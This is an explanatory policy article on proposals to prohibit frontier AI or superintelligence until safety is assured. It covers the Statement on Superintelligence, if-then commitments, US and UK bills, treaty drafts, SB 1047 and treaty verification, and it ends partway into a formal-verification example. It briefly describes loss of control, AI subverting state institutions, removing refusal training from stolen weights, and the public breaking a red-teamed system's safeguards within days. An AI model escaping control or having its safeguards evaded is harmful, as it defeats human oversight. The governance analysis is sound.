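# Permitting Frontier AI Development Only Once Safety Is Assured, and How That Assurance Could Be Verified

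## What a conditional development policy is

A conditional development policy prohibits the development of certain AI systems until a stated safety condition is met. Such proposals concern frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time) and the more capable systems that AI companies hope to build next. The best-known example is the one-sentence *Statement on Superintelligence*, which the Future of Life Institute, a US non-profit, published on 22 October 2025. Its signatories call for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence", "not lifted before" two conditions are met. There must be "broad scientific consensus" that developers will build it "safely and controllably", and the public must also support it strongly, which the Statement calls "strong public buy-in".

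More than 700 people signed at the launch, including the Nobel laureate and AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, Prince Harry and the political strategist Steve Bannon, according to AFP's *Celebrities, AI giants urge end to superintelligence quest* (2025). The number has since grown to 134,015, according to the Institute's list of its open letters. Signing did not commit anyone to a draft law. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who signed, called the text common sense and said it was not a detailed policy proposal. It is still a useful example because any longer proposal has to fill the gaps it leaves.

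### The five parts

A conditional development policy must specify what it covers, what happens by default, what must be true before the restriction ends (the lifting condition), how strong the evidence for that must be (the standard of proof), and who judges.

Defining which systems the policy covers is difficult. The Statement's preamble describes superintelligence as AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". The launch press release, which the Institute's site now carries under a later date as Hardin (2026), *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, says "most cognitive tasks" instead. A system that beat every human at mathematics, programming and legal analysis but could not negotiate or run a laboratory might meet the press release's definition but not the preamble's. Under either definition, nobody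 can measure a system's performance before it exists. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues propose a treaty as one way to put the Statement into practice. They use training compute, the number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model, as a proxy. They admit that nobody knows how much training compute would produce a dangerous system.

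How much current work a rule would restrict depends on this choice. In *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who signed the Statement, interprets it as blocking only actions with a substantial chance of directly creating superintelligence, not ordinary AI. The policy analyst Dean Ball, whose objections Mowshowitz reports, could not see how existing research would continue in practice. The Statement's wording does not settle which of them is right.

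The clearest part of the policy is its default, which prohibits development. Even so, signatories describe the proposal in opposite ways. Stuart Russell, co-author of a standard AI textbook, says in the press release that it is "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety measures. Another signatory, in a 2026 guest commentary for RUSI, a British defence think tank, presents it as a way to prevent superintelligence outright. Both descriptions are accurate but partial, since Russell focuses on the condition for lifting the prohibition and the other signatory focuses on the default.

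The prohibition can be lifted only if both conditions are met. Public buy-in is separate from safety, so a superintelligence shown to be safe would stay prohibited if the public did not want it. The words "not lifted before" make these conditions a minimum, so governments could keep the prohibition even after both were met. One reader of Mowshowitz's post asked whether any technology, from fire to mobile phones, had ever met both conditions.

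The signatories define both the standard of proof and the judge only as "broad scientific consensus", without saying which scientists must agree, what share of them, or on what question. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, considers a standing council of experts whose approval would relax a treaty's limits. The council might estimate the chance of human extinction from unrestricted development over, say, 25 years. But governments might weigh mass unemployment against extinction differently from the council, or be more or less cautious about both, and Finke expects this potential disagreement to make some of them reluctant to join.

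### When the evidence is inconclusive

A conditional development policy resembles three others: a timed pause, a permanent ban, and an if-then commitment, under which development continues unless a stated danger sign appears. The differences are clearest when researchers have tested a system seriously and still cannot say whether it is safe.

| Policy | Default | What changes the default | If the evidence is inconclusive |
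|---|---|---|---|
| Timed pause | Development stops until a set date | The date arrives | Development resumes on the date |
| Permanent ban | Development stops | Nothing in the rule itself | Development stays stopped |
| If-then commitment | Development continues | A stated danger sign appears | Development continues |
| Conditional development policy | Development stops | The lifting condition holds, to the required standard | Development stays stopped |

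Only the ban and the conditional policy keep development stopped for as long as there is doubt about its safety. Such doubt is likely for frontier AI, so much of the argument depends on whether a policy permits or prohibits development by default.

The usual example of a timed pause is an earlier open letter, the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023). It asked all laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, for "at least 6 months". The Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) explained that general research and the use of products already on the market could continue. The letter also called for powerful systems to be developed "only once we are confident" that the effects would be positive and the risks manageable. This gave a condition for lifting a pause, but no mechanism for applying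 it. According to The Decoder's *The AI Pause group is back with another warning about superintelligence*, the letter did not affect the industry's pace. Everyone can agree when a fixed date has passed, but Finke observes that developers who expect the limit to lapse can spend the waiting time preparing to speed up.

If-then commitments come mostly from AI companies. Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea, sets out their form in his primer *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (Carnegie Endowment, 2024): if a model has capability X, protections Y must be in place, and the developer delays if they are not. His worked example is a model whose coaching could give a malicious person with no relevant expertise a substantial chance (he suggests more than 10 per cent) of making and releasing a weapon of mass destruction. A developer with such a model could not release it, or even store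 it, without strong safeguards. Because tests may miss the capability, Karnofsky recommends a buffer, with the safeguards required once tests suggest that the capability is near. A wide buffer brings the two defaults closer together, but they still differ because the developer carries on when the tests show nothing either way.

*Taking control* (2023) argues that company policies built on tests for dangerous capabilities reverse the burden of proof, because scaling continues until the risks have already materialised. It proposes instead to prohibit development above a compute threshold unless developers supply affirmative evidence of safety. In *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (2026), Andrea Miotti of the campaign group ControlAI similarly urges governments to act now instead of waiting for another warning shot.

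Karnofsky defends if-then commitments partly on political grounds. People who expect dangerous capabilities next year and people who never expect them can sign the same commitment, because it requires little unless the capabilities appear. A conditional policy lacks this appeal to sceptics because it restricts development from the first day. Karnofsky also concedes that if-then commitments probably cannot be cautious enough for people who think the risks are huge and imminent. The disagreement is largely about whether it is worse to stop a harmless system or to continue with a dangerous one, and better tests would narrow it but not remove it.

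A conditional policy differs in practice from a permanent ban only if the evidence of safety can one day become conclusive. Karnofsky thinks it will probably never be possible "to fully rule out" that a model has a dangerous capability. If he is right, a conditional policy that required this would amount to a permanent ban. However, a treaty that imposed a permanent ban could still be ended. Finke points out that under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, the parties can end any treaty if they all consent, whether or not its text provides for this.

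Ball would have found an unconditional ban less objectionable. He wrote that he would have kept quiet if the sentence had been "we shouldn't do this ever", but "until proven safe" worried him. Kokotajlo was surprised, because he had assumed the condition was meant to win over people like Ball. Yet someone has to decide when the condition has been met, and Ball's larger fear was that enforcing the Statement would take a global body with unchecked power. Some politicians ask for more than one policy at once. Congresswoman Yassamin Ansari, quoted in Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*, wants a pause on advanced AI and a ban on superintelligence.

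### What could count as a guarantee

Ball paraphrased the signatories' condition as "until proven safe", but they had asked for consensus, which is a different standard. Much of the argument about whether anyone can guarantee the safety of AI depends on what "guarantee" means. An effective guarantee is assurance strong enough to act on, which can be read in at least three ways.

Assurance may mean a proof. For example, a bicycle lock with three dials of ten digits has exactly 1,000 settings, so anyone who tries them all will open it. This follows without any testing, provided that the lock is built as described. The counterpart in AI would be formal verification, a mathematical proof that a system meets a precisely written specification.

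Assurance may mean keeping the probability of harm below a set limit. For example, a town might build a flood wall high enough that the river should overtop it in no more than one year in a hundred. The town could still flood, but residents know roughly how much risk they have accepted. *Affirmative safety* (2024) applies this approach to AI. Before developing or deploying a high-risk system, a developer would have to show that certain risks stay below thresholds set by a regulator.

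Assurance may also mean a reviewed judgement. For example, a driving examiner sits beside a learner for about half an hour and decides whether to let her drive alone. A trained judge follows a procedure and keeps a record, but proves no theorem and usually produces no number. "Broad scientific consensus" is a standard of this kind. So is the 2023 letter's demand for systems that are "safe beyond a reasonable doubt", a phrase taken from the criminal courts.

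The readings can share one document, a safety case. This is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use, and someone has to read it and decide whether to accept it. *Safety Cases* (2024) adapts the method from six British industries to advanced AI. The evidence can change as the science does. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) cites a suggestion that developers might at first rely on tests showing that a system lacks some capability, and later on mathematical models or formal proofs.

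The decision-maker who reads the safety case is a weak point. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, warn that a safety case used to be fair evidence that its writers understood the system, but that haste and AI-generated paperwork are making this less true. They propose that the decision-maker show she understands the system and the safety argument by explaining them, using them to make predictions, and challenging them. She would also list what she does not understand. They devised tests for this and worked through the method for a fictional robotics company, but nobody has taken the tests yet.

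Mowshowitz doubts that anyone can ever "prove" a superintelligence safe. He wants the risk to be very low, though not zero, as with most other technologies. Another supporter of the Statement, whom he names only as Simeon, thinks developers can prove safety before building. The two might therefore disagree completely about when the Statement's condition had been met.

Three separate questions underlie the readings: whether the system is safe, whether anyone can know that it is, and whether outsiders can check the claim. A system might be harmless even though nobody can show it, and a conditional policy would then hold back something good. Scher and colleagues list lost benefits among the drawbacks of their own proposal. Knowing whether a system is safe is technically difficult. Karnofsky notes that a model that seems incapable in tests may perform differently with other prompts, further training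 or better tools.

Checking can fail even where the knowledge exists, because the company holds the evidence. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) draws on a dissent by Judge Weeramantry at the International Court of Justice in 1995, when New Zealand tried to reopen its case over French nuclear tests. He argued that the party creating a possibly irreversible danger should bear the burden of proof, since it may hold most of the information. The paper extends the argument to AI developers, on the grounds that they ought to understand the threat from their products before selling them. But Scher and colleagues describe the inner workings of today's models as effectively opaque to human observers. Shifting the burden of proof can get information out of companies that have it, but it cannot produce understanding that nobody has. In that case, it only determines who bears the consequences of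 the ignorance.

Finke finds that the more closely a lifting condition tracks the real level of risk, the harder it generally is for rival governments to agree that it has been met. A calendar date is easy to check but nearly uninformative about risk, while "safely and controllably" is close to the opposite extreme.

### From training to release

A condition can apply before training starts, during training, when the developer first uses the system internally, or at public release. Most products first face regulatory review at public release, which is late for AI.

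An AI model can cause harm before it is released. Its weights, the numbers that training produces, can be stolen as soon as they exist, and Karnofsky notes that anyone who has them can undo the training that makes the model refuse dangerous requests. Staff may also use an unreleased model to help build its successor. CeSIA, The Future Society and AI Safety Connect's *Statement on RSI 2026* (2026) urges limits on this process, called recursive self-improvement, all of which could take place before release. Loss of control, where people can no longer correct or stop a system, could also begin during training or testing. A rule that governs only release would not cover these risks, which is why Scher and colleagues would restrict training itself, along with some research.

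The earlier the condition applies, however, the less evidence there is to judge. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025), a design for a single joint project to build human-level AI, argues that the project should strictly follow an affirmative safety standard, but that watertight safety cases for very advanced models may be impossible before those models are trained. It therefore proposes that technical teams would present a safety case to the project's board before passing each of several predetermined thresholds, so that each decision could draw on what the previous stage had revealed. This reduces the evidence problem at each step, but someone still has to approve the first step on evidence from weaker systems.

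A proposal can easily apply its condition at a stage that doesn't match its reasoning. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, for example, endorses the view that AI risks "can only be effectively addressed at the design stage", but applies its condition at the point of sale.

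## How proposed laws and treaties word the condition

Anyone drafting a law has to turn a phrase like "safely and controllably" into words that a court or an inspector can apply. Two bills of September 2026, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in the US Congress and the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill in the British Parliament, would ban superintelligence. Two other texts propose treaties. One is by Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit. The other is the Conditional AI Safety Treaty, proposed at the end of *International Agreements on AI Safety*. This section also includes an older bill, California's SB 1047 of 2024, because its standard of proof changed so much while it was before the legislature.

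The American Act has two rows in the table because its ban and its pause end in different ways. The table includes both the first and last versions of SB 1047.

| Text | What it covers | Default | What ends or relaxes the restriction | Standard of proof | Who judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Act, ban | AI that exceeds humans in most fields or could disempower humanity, and systems with listed "precursor" traits | Prohibited | Only a new law | None | Congress |
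| US Act, pause | Systems trained with at least 10²⁵ operations | Stopped | A new department has its staff and its safety rules | None concerning safety | Nobody judges safety at this point |
| UK bill (ControlAI's draft) | AI that could seriously damage national security by defeating or evading the state | Prohibited | The offences contain no exception for safe systems | "Reasonable degree of assurance", for the minister's precautions only | Minister, Parliament, courts |
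| MIRI draft treaty | Training above a compute limit, and some research | Stopped | Working alignment methods, controls on misuse, a monitored global project | Established consensus, for the alignment methods | Experts, for the alignment methods |
| Conditional AI Safety Treaty | Development above a compute threshold | Allowed under audit | Not applicable: auditors may impose a pause | Risks are "unacceptable" | Network of AI safety institutes |
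| SB 1047, first version | The largest new models | Allowed with extra safeguards | The developer makes a "positive safety determination" | Hazardous capability reasonably excluded | Developer |
| SB 1047, final version | The largest and costliest new models | Allowed with safeguards | Not applicable | Reasonable care | Developer, then courts |

Of these proposed laws and treaties, only the MIRI draft would both stop development and make its resumption depend on what people have learned about safety.

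### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Senator Bernie Sanders's office announced the American legislation on 3 September 2026. Sanders, a Vermont independent, introduced S. 5493 in the Senate on 23 September, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, introduced H.R. 10538 in the House the next day, according to The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper. The Senate bill went to the Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation, and the House bill went to the Committee on Oversight and Government Reform.

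The sponsors narrowed their description of superintelligence in those three weeks. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary Sanders and Casar issued with the September 3 announcement, applied the term to AI with capabilities that "match or exceed" human ones across "a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone could easily modify to reach that level. The press release for the formal introduction, reprinted as the Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, applies it to AI that exceeds human performance "across most domains". A system that only matched a competent professional at law, accounting and programming might meet the first description but not the second. Both descriptions also cover any AI capable of disempowering humanity, including by overthrowing the US government, regardless of how it compares with people at other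 tasks.

The Act's ban on superintelligence is permanent. A developer could not lift it by showing that its system was safe, and Congress would have to pass another law to reverse it. On this point the Act is stricter than the *Statement on Superintelligence*, which describes circumstances in which its prohibition might end.

The pause applies to less capable systems. The House bill covers those trained with at least 10²⁵ operations, a figure that the head of the new department would adjust every year. One chip performing 10¹⁵ operations a second would take more than 300 years to do that many, though 10,000 of them working together would take less than twelve days. During the pause, nobody could train, modify or fine-tune a covered system, or deploy one that was still unreleased. Taken literally, this would also stop a company from retraining a released model to fix a flaw.

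According to The Standard, the pause would end once the new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had established the required safety rules. Neither condition requires a finding that AI is safe. If researchers found a reliable way to control frontier systems three months into the pause, development would still be stopped while the department recruited. The pause could also end before researchers had solved the technical problem, if the department recruited quickly, and safety would then depend on how strict the new rules were.

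People could also try to influence when the condition is met. Finke expects companies to work hard to satisfy any lifting condition, whatever its purpose, and expects opponents of AI to try to keep restrictions in place after they stop being useful. An administration hostile to the Act could staff the department quickly and publish weak rules. One that favoured a longer pause could leave posts empty, since an agency with a single vacancy is arguably not fully staffed.

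Sanders had already used an institutional condition of this sort in March. His bill, the U.S. Senate's *To impose a moratorium on the construction of new data centers* (2026), would halt building until Congress enacts legislation that "safeguards the public from the dangers of artificial intelligence". The condition adds little legally, because Congress can end any statutory moratorium by passing a law. Its use is political, because it shows the industry what it would have to accept for the moratorium to end.

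After the pause, the Act comes closer to a conditional development policy. Advanced systems would need federal approval before deployment, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). The sponsors also want the department to monitor frontier systems at every stage, with advice from a board of experts. The Act leaves the department to decide what a developer would have to show to get approval. It could require a proof, a limit on the probability of harm or a reviewed judgement, and these would produce very different regimes.

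### Whether the Act bans systems already in use

Del Schlangen, writing in the libertarian magazine Reason, objects that the Act would outlaw current AI. He cites the bill's definition of a "superintelligence precursor characteristic" as anything that "could lead to" superintelligence. The bill lists six such characteristics and would bar anyone from developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system that displayed even one. The first is the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate AI research and development, and another concerns hacking around restrictions.

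Schlangen then quotes the sponsors' own press release, in which they warn that AI models can already hack into computers and "can automate research to build smarter AI". If that is true, today's leading models have at least two of the banned traits. He also cites a November estimate by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as in an earlier period, mostly because the company used AI in its research. Schlangen accepts that people could argue over whether this counts as "greatly" accelerating research, but he thinks the press release's word "automate" leaves less room for argument.

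On his reading, two of the bill's provisions are also in tension. The pause exempts systems already on the market, but a ban on possessing anything with a precursor trait would cover them. Individuals who recklessly breached certain provisions could go to prison for up to 20 years, so companies would need to know which provision prevails.

The sponsors' best answer is that they intend much of this breadth. When the bill was introduced, Casar said it "would immediately halt other dangerous AI capabilities", such as developing biochemical weapons or new AI. The department would supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, which suggests that a developer might be able to repair an offending model and keep it. But Casar's statement came two months before Schlangen's article, and it does not settle what would happen to a model that millions of people were using when the law took effect. When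 asked in November how a ban on recursive self-improvement would work, Casar referred to the Act. He also spoke of a "skinny bill" limited to that subject.

A skinny bill may have better prospects than the Act. The Los Angeles Times thought the Act was unlikely to pass a Republican Congress. Landes's *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban* reports that Democrats have since won both chambers in the November midterms. The sponsors had said that the Act should be a top priority if that happened, and Ansari, one of the original House co-sponsors, wants action on the first day. But bills still in committee lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027, so the sponsors would have to reintroduce theirs. They would also face opposition from President Trump. Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* reports that, a day before the bill's introduction,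 he promised the UN General Assembly to encourage superintelligence, "not rein it in". Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both chambers, which is presumably why Casar is interested in a version that some Republicans might support.

### The British bill

The campaign group ControlAI drafted the British bill and published it on 7 September 2026, a day before the Labour MP Alex Sobel was due to present it, according to MLex's *UK proposed law to ban superintelligent AI published by campaign group* (2026). It is a private member's bill, sponsored by a backbencher rather than the government. Pinsent Masons points out in *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI* that such bills very rarely become law, because Parliament gives them little time. Figueiredo (2026) reports in *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* that the government will not support this bill but is exploring narrower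 measures on national security. The bill's second reading, the first debate on its principles, was set for 13 November.

ControlAI's draft *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill* defines a superintelligence as an AI system that can seriously damage the security of the United Kingdom because it is able to neutralise, evade or subvert the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services or the police. The definition does not compare the system to human intelligence, so the bill would prohibit building a narrow system with that ability but allow a highly intelligent one without it.

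The draft also regulates capabilities that could precede superintelligence, because it would be unsafe to wait and see whether a system can defeat the army. It names four "precursor skills": attacking computer systems, manipulating people into harmful acts, acquiring money and other resources, and developing high-risk technologies such as biological weapons. A skill counts only if the AI can exercise it independently, without meaningful human control. The draft treats automated AI research more harshly, making it an offence to pursue it intentionally, with the same penalties as for building superintelligence. An individual could get life imprisonment. A company could face a fine of £18 million or 10 per cent of its worldwide turnover, whichever was greater, and the court would order the destruction of the model's weights unless it needed them as evidence.

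Under the draft, developers get no credit for building a superintelligence carefully. Someone who intentionally worked on one could not defend the work by arguing that it would bring benefits or that it followed a voluntary safety code. A court deciding whether a developer had been reckless would consider extra precautions meant to prevent superintelligence, but not those meant to manage it once it existed, such as a containment system.

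The draft mentions assurance in an unusual place, a "precautionary assessment" that the minister must give Parliament. The minister must prescribe precautions that stop developers from materially improving the precursor skills, such as filtering training data and not rewarding the relevant behaviour during training. The assessment must come first. It must describe how things could go wrong, explain how each precaution would reduce the danger, and present evidence that the precautions together provide "a reasonable degree of assurance". It must also argue that they restrict no more than the dangers require. The minister would review it at least every six months.

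A precautionary assessment resembles a safety case, but the government writes it, and it assesses a set of rules. Advocates of affirmative safety usually want the developer to bear the burden of proof instead. One practical advantage of a precautionary assessment is that Parliament would see the reasoning behind the restrictions and could challenge it in public, whereas a developer's evidence about its own model is likely to contain trade secrets. But the assessment would not show whether a particular model was safe, and a bad one would weaken the rules for every developer.

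Both bills regulate capabilities as well as computing power. Finke sees some promise in capability limits because they might track the danger directly and so never need relaxing, whereas a limit on training compute is only a stand-in. He does not rely on them because, he says, nobody has defined levels of capability in a way that withstands determined attempts to evade the definition. Schlangen's dispute with the American bill over "automate" shows a related difficulty, since a definition loose enough to be hard to evade may cover systems that nobody meant to ban.

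### The treaty drafts and SB 1047

The MIRI draft names several things that should be in place before its limits end. Finke quotes three: "established consensus about the efficacy of ASI-alignment methods" (ASI means artificial superintelligence), "strong misuse and proliferation controls", and a "globally-monitored AI development project that proceeds with due caution". How anyone would establish the consensus is a hard question, taken up later with the surveys of experts. Governments could confirm fairly easily that the global project existed, but to judge whether it was proceeding with "due caution" they would still have to decide when it was safe to proceed, so the project would need its own lifting condition. Finke accepts this, though he thinks a single project could answer the question under much better circumstances than rival companies can.

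Despite its name, the Conditional AI Safety Treaty would let development continue unless a network of national AI safety institutes found the risks unacceptable and paused it. The institutes would oversee audits of developers working above a compute threshold, covering their models, information security and management. If the auditors could not tell whether a model was dangerous, the outcome would depend on whether they treated that uncertainty as an unacceptable risk. An institute that always did so would in effect allow development only once safety was assured.

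SB 1047 began with a demanding standard that was removed in stages. The version that state senator Scott Wiener introduced in February 2024 required a developer to consider, before training one of the largest models, whether it could make a "positive safety determination". To make one, the developer had to be able to reasonably exclude the possibility that the model would have, or come close to having, a hazardous capability, such as helping someone make a weapon of mass destruction. A developer that could not make the determination could still train the model but took on further duties, including keeping the ability to shut the model down completely. Even in the bill's strictest version, a finding of safety exempted the developer from these safeguards but was not required for training.

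Legislators renamed the determination a "limited duty exemption" and later dropped it. By summer, the bill required developers to provide "reasonable assurance" that they would not produce a model posing an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Amendments in August replaced this with a duty to take "reasonable care". Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024.

The change from assurance to care altered the substance of the requirement. A positive safety determination is a claim about the model, and is false if the model turns out to be dangerous, whereas reasonable care, a standard from negligence law, concerns the developer's conduct. A company that runs every test its competitors run, hires outside auditors, and releases a model that then helps someone attack a power grid may well have taken reasonable care. Developers preferred a standard they could know they had met, but meeting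 it no longer implied much about whether the model was safe.

Current law in Europe and the United States does not require prior proof of safety either. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses systemic risk. The model's provider must notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, reduce the risks it finds and report serious incidents, but needs no approval before training or release. The American bill would stop development at the same threshold. But Executive Order 14409 currently rules out mandatory licensing before the release of new models, according to The Standard. Developers can voluntarily share models with the government before release through a process President Trump created in June 2026, according to ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*.

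### How earlier treaties ended

Legislators can repeal a national law whenever they have the votes, but an international agreement needs to set out in advance how it can end. The drafts have mostly concentrated on the restrictions. Finke looked for precedents in eight arms and environmental regimes. None lists criteria that, once met, would void the entire treaty, though most specify how a country may leave before the aim has been achieved.

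Arms control treaties typically let a state withdraw if it decides that "extraordinary events" related to the treaty's subject have jeopardised its "supreme interests". START, the 1991 treaty in which the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to reduce their nuclear arsenals, required six months' notice. The Biological Weapons Convention requires three months' notice, and the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons requires twelve. The prohibition treaty also does not let a country at war leave until the war is over, but no nuclear-armed state has joined it.

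States have rarely used these withdrawal clauses, and some withdrawals have been contentious. North Korea gave notice under the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1993, reversed the decision before the notice period ended, and announced its withdrawal again in 2003, which many other parties still do not recognise. The United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002, citing threats from terrorists and rogue states that the negotiators had not had in mind thirty years earlier. It has also withdrawn twice from the Paris Agreement on climate change, rejoining in between.

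Other treaties expire after a fixed term or let a party end them. START had a term of fifteen years, with a possible extension of five. Its successor, New START, had a ten-year term, which the parties extended once, a month before it was due to expire. Russia then suspended its participation, and the treaty has since lapsed. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which limited the size of warships and their guns, allowed any party to end it after about fourteen years with two years' notice. Japan did so, after several parties had already broken the treaty in spirit or in full.

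It is not very surprising that these treaties lack a safety condition, since the people who negotiated over nuclear warheads did not expect them to become safe enough to build without limit. A conditional policy on AI, by contrast, assumes that the restricted technology may become acceptable and that its owners will then badly want to use it. The closest parallel Finke finds is the 1985 Vienna Convention on the ozone layer. Its parties were too unsure of the science to agree on particular emissions cuts, so they agreed to study the matter first, and binding limits came later in the Montreal Protocol. Finke would keep the two stages, but because AI advances much faster than the ozone layer was thinning, he would impose restrictions at the start and postpone agreement on the condition for lifting them.

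### Seven ways to end a restriction

Finke grades seven types of lifting condition on four qualities governments would want. Accuracy means the condition holds when the risk has really fallen, even if interested parties try to manipulate it. Verifiability means everyone can tell whether the condition has been met. Preservation of sovereignty means a government can still change its mind. Precedent means similar conditions have worked before.

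In his main scenario, the NATO states and China have agreed to cap the compute used in training and would raise the cap in steps as the conditions were met. He also assumes that they fear AI about as much as governments feared nuclear war in the 1960s, so he ranks accuracy first, then sovereignty, verifiability and precedent. Less frightened governments would care more about the last three.

| Lifting condition | Accuracy | Sovereignty | Verifiability | Precedent |
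|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Medium | Low | High | Medium |
| Fixed time limit | Low | Medium | High | High |
| Withdrawal after extraordinary events | Low | High | Low | Medium |
| No AI-related incidents | Medium | Medium | High | Low |
| A single global AI project | Medium | Low | High | Low |
| Progress in preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Conditions specified later | Not graded | High | Not graded | Medium |

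Finke's grades are one researcher's judgements, and some are open to argument. He grades the absence of incidents as medium for accuracy and high for verifiability, but his own discussion suggests that both grades are too high. An opponent of AI could stage an incident to keep the restrictions in place. Investigators may be unable to tell whether the system, its user or its manufacturer caused the harm. One database counted 370 incidents in 2025 and attributed 211 of them to malicious actors, so the number depends heavily on how such people behave. Most importantly, a year without incidents under the restrictions shows little about what would happen if they were lifted.

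Only "progress in preparedness" gets a high grade for accuracy. Finke uses the term for everything that would reduce the danger, from research on alignment to plans for mass unemployment. It covers several possible conditions, and he does not endorse any one of them. A council of experts might give its approval, or it might list problems, like the Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics, and relax the limits once researchers had solved them. The list could include proofs of safety, and the next section examines what such proofs could cover. Governments might also have to publish plans for the economic and diplomatic effects of advanced AI.

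Another possible condition is based on attempts to break a model's safeguards. In an experiment that Finke describes, paid testers spent a combined 3,000 hours trying to get harmful answers out of a protected system, and none succeeded on all ten test cases. A treaty could adopt a stricter version of this test, requiring that a system above some level of capability produce no harmful output at all. But when the researchers opened the challenge to the public, several people found methods within five days that worked on all ten cases. If a treaty had accepted the original result, governments would have relaxed the limits and learned of the mistake in the same week.

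A law or treaty could also require that people be able to explain a model's outputs completely. Interpretability researchers try to break a model's computation into "features", distinct concepts that a person can recognise. If they could list all of a model's features, say when each one arises, and use them to account for its outputs, that would be significant evidence about how the model would behave. There is no agreed test for this yet, so a treaty that relied on it would have to define what counts as a complete explanation before inspectors could check for one.

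### Checking the limit and checking the condition

Under a treaty on AI, governments would need to verify both whether the others are obeying the limit while it lasts and whether the condition for lifting it has been met. Finke suspects that the methods for these two tasks will not overlap much.

Compliance can be checked largely by monitoring chips, because a large training run needs many specialised chips in one place or connected to one another. Inspectors can look for the chips, track who owns them and check what they are doing. Scher and colleagues base their proposed agreement on this kind of monitoring. ControlAI proposes a domestic equivalent, under which major suppliers of computing power would record who used it, how much they used and, as far as the suppliers knew, for what purpose. Any supplier would have to report a suspected offence. Nuclear arms control provides a good precedent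 for inspections. Parties to the Non-Proliferation Treaty accepted inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency because they believed the alternative could be catastrophic, though no international body had held such powers before.

A stronger mechanism would also let states enforce the limit. Some researchers have proposed that signatories hold digital keys to one another's AI infrastructure, so that any of them could halt development by withholding its key. Finke hopes for something like this but does not assume it. Without it, he expects damage to a country's reputation to be the main deterrent to violations.

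None of this shows whether it would be safe to raise the limit. Suppose that two rival states cap training at 10²⁵ operations and inspect each other's data centres for five years. The inspectors might correctly report that neither side has exceeded the cap, but they would not have learned whether people could control a model trained with ten times as many operations. Finding that out would take research, and the two governments would have to trust each other's scientists as well as each other's chip counts. If an American company claimed to have solved the problem, Chinese experts might want to examine the model themselves, and the company might refuse to give a rival government that much access.

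A fixed cap on compute would not keep the danger constant, even if everyone obeyed it. Finke notes that such a cap does not stop progress, because developers keep improving their algorithms and training data. A model trained at the limit in the fifth year could be considerably more capable than one trained at the limit in the first. The yearly adjustment in the American bill would let the department lower its threshold in response. A treaty would need a similar provision, because otherwise its parties could comply fully and still build the systems it was meant to prevent.

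### A recommendation of five years

Finke concludes that governments should leave the condition for lifting the cap out of the initial treaty. They would set up an organisation to propose conditions within five years, while the cap was in force. Its proposals would have to address AI that escapes human control, catastrophic misuse, and catastrophic effects on society. The governments would then have to agree to the proposals, which is meant to prevent the organisation from imposing conditions that some consider reckless and others impossible. If the governments could not agree, they could extend the treaty by two years or end it.

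A state could leave earlier after extraordinary events by giving four months' notice. Finke bases this figure on a scenario in which a country outside the treaty acquires enough chips to catch up and starts building a data centre. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months, so signatories would have time to respond before that country could begin training. The notice period is fairly short, at the 28th percentile of 86 agreements that two other researchers analysed. Finke would omit the withdrawal clause if every country capable of building frontier AI had signed.

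The plan gives researchers time to work out a sensible condition while asking governments to give up little sovereignty. It is weak if the research fails, because extending the treaty requires agreement. A government that wanted the limits gone could reject every proposed condition, refuse the extra two years and wait for the treaty to end. Development would then resume with the evidence still inconclusive, as it would after a timed pause. To keep the limits in place by default, as a conditional development policy would, the treaty would have to stay in force until its parties agreed on a condition and met it. Finke gives treaties without a lifting condition a low grade for sovereignty, which suggests that governments would be reluctant to sign that version.

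## What mathematical proof could guarantee

A treaty could require proofs of safety before governments relaxed its limits. A proof can cover every situation a system might encounter, while tests cover only some, and a rival government can check a proof without trusting whoever wrote it. But a proof is about a mathematical description of a system, so its value depends on how accurately it describes the real system.

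### A program, a specification and a proof

A small program is enough to show how formal verification works. Consider a hospital pump that gives a patient a painkiller on request but should never give more than 50 units in a day. Its program could be this short:

```
total = 0
for each request of r units:
    if total + r is at most 50:
        deliver r units
        add r to total
    otherwise:
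        deliver nothing
```

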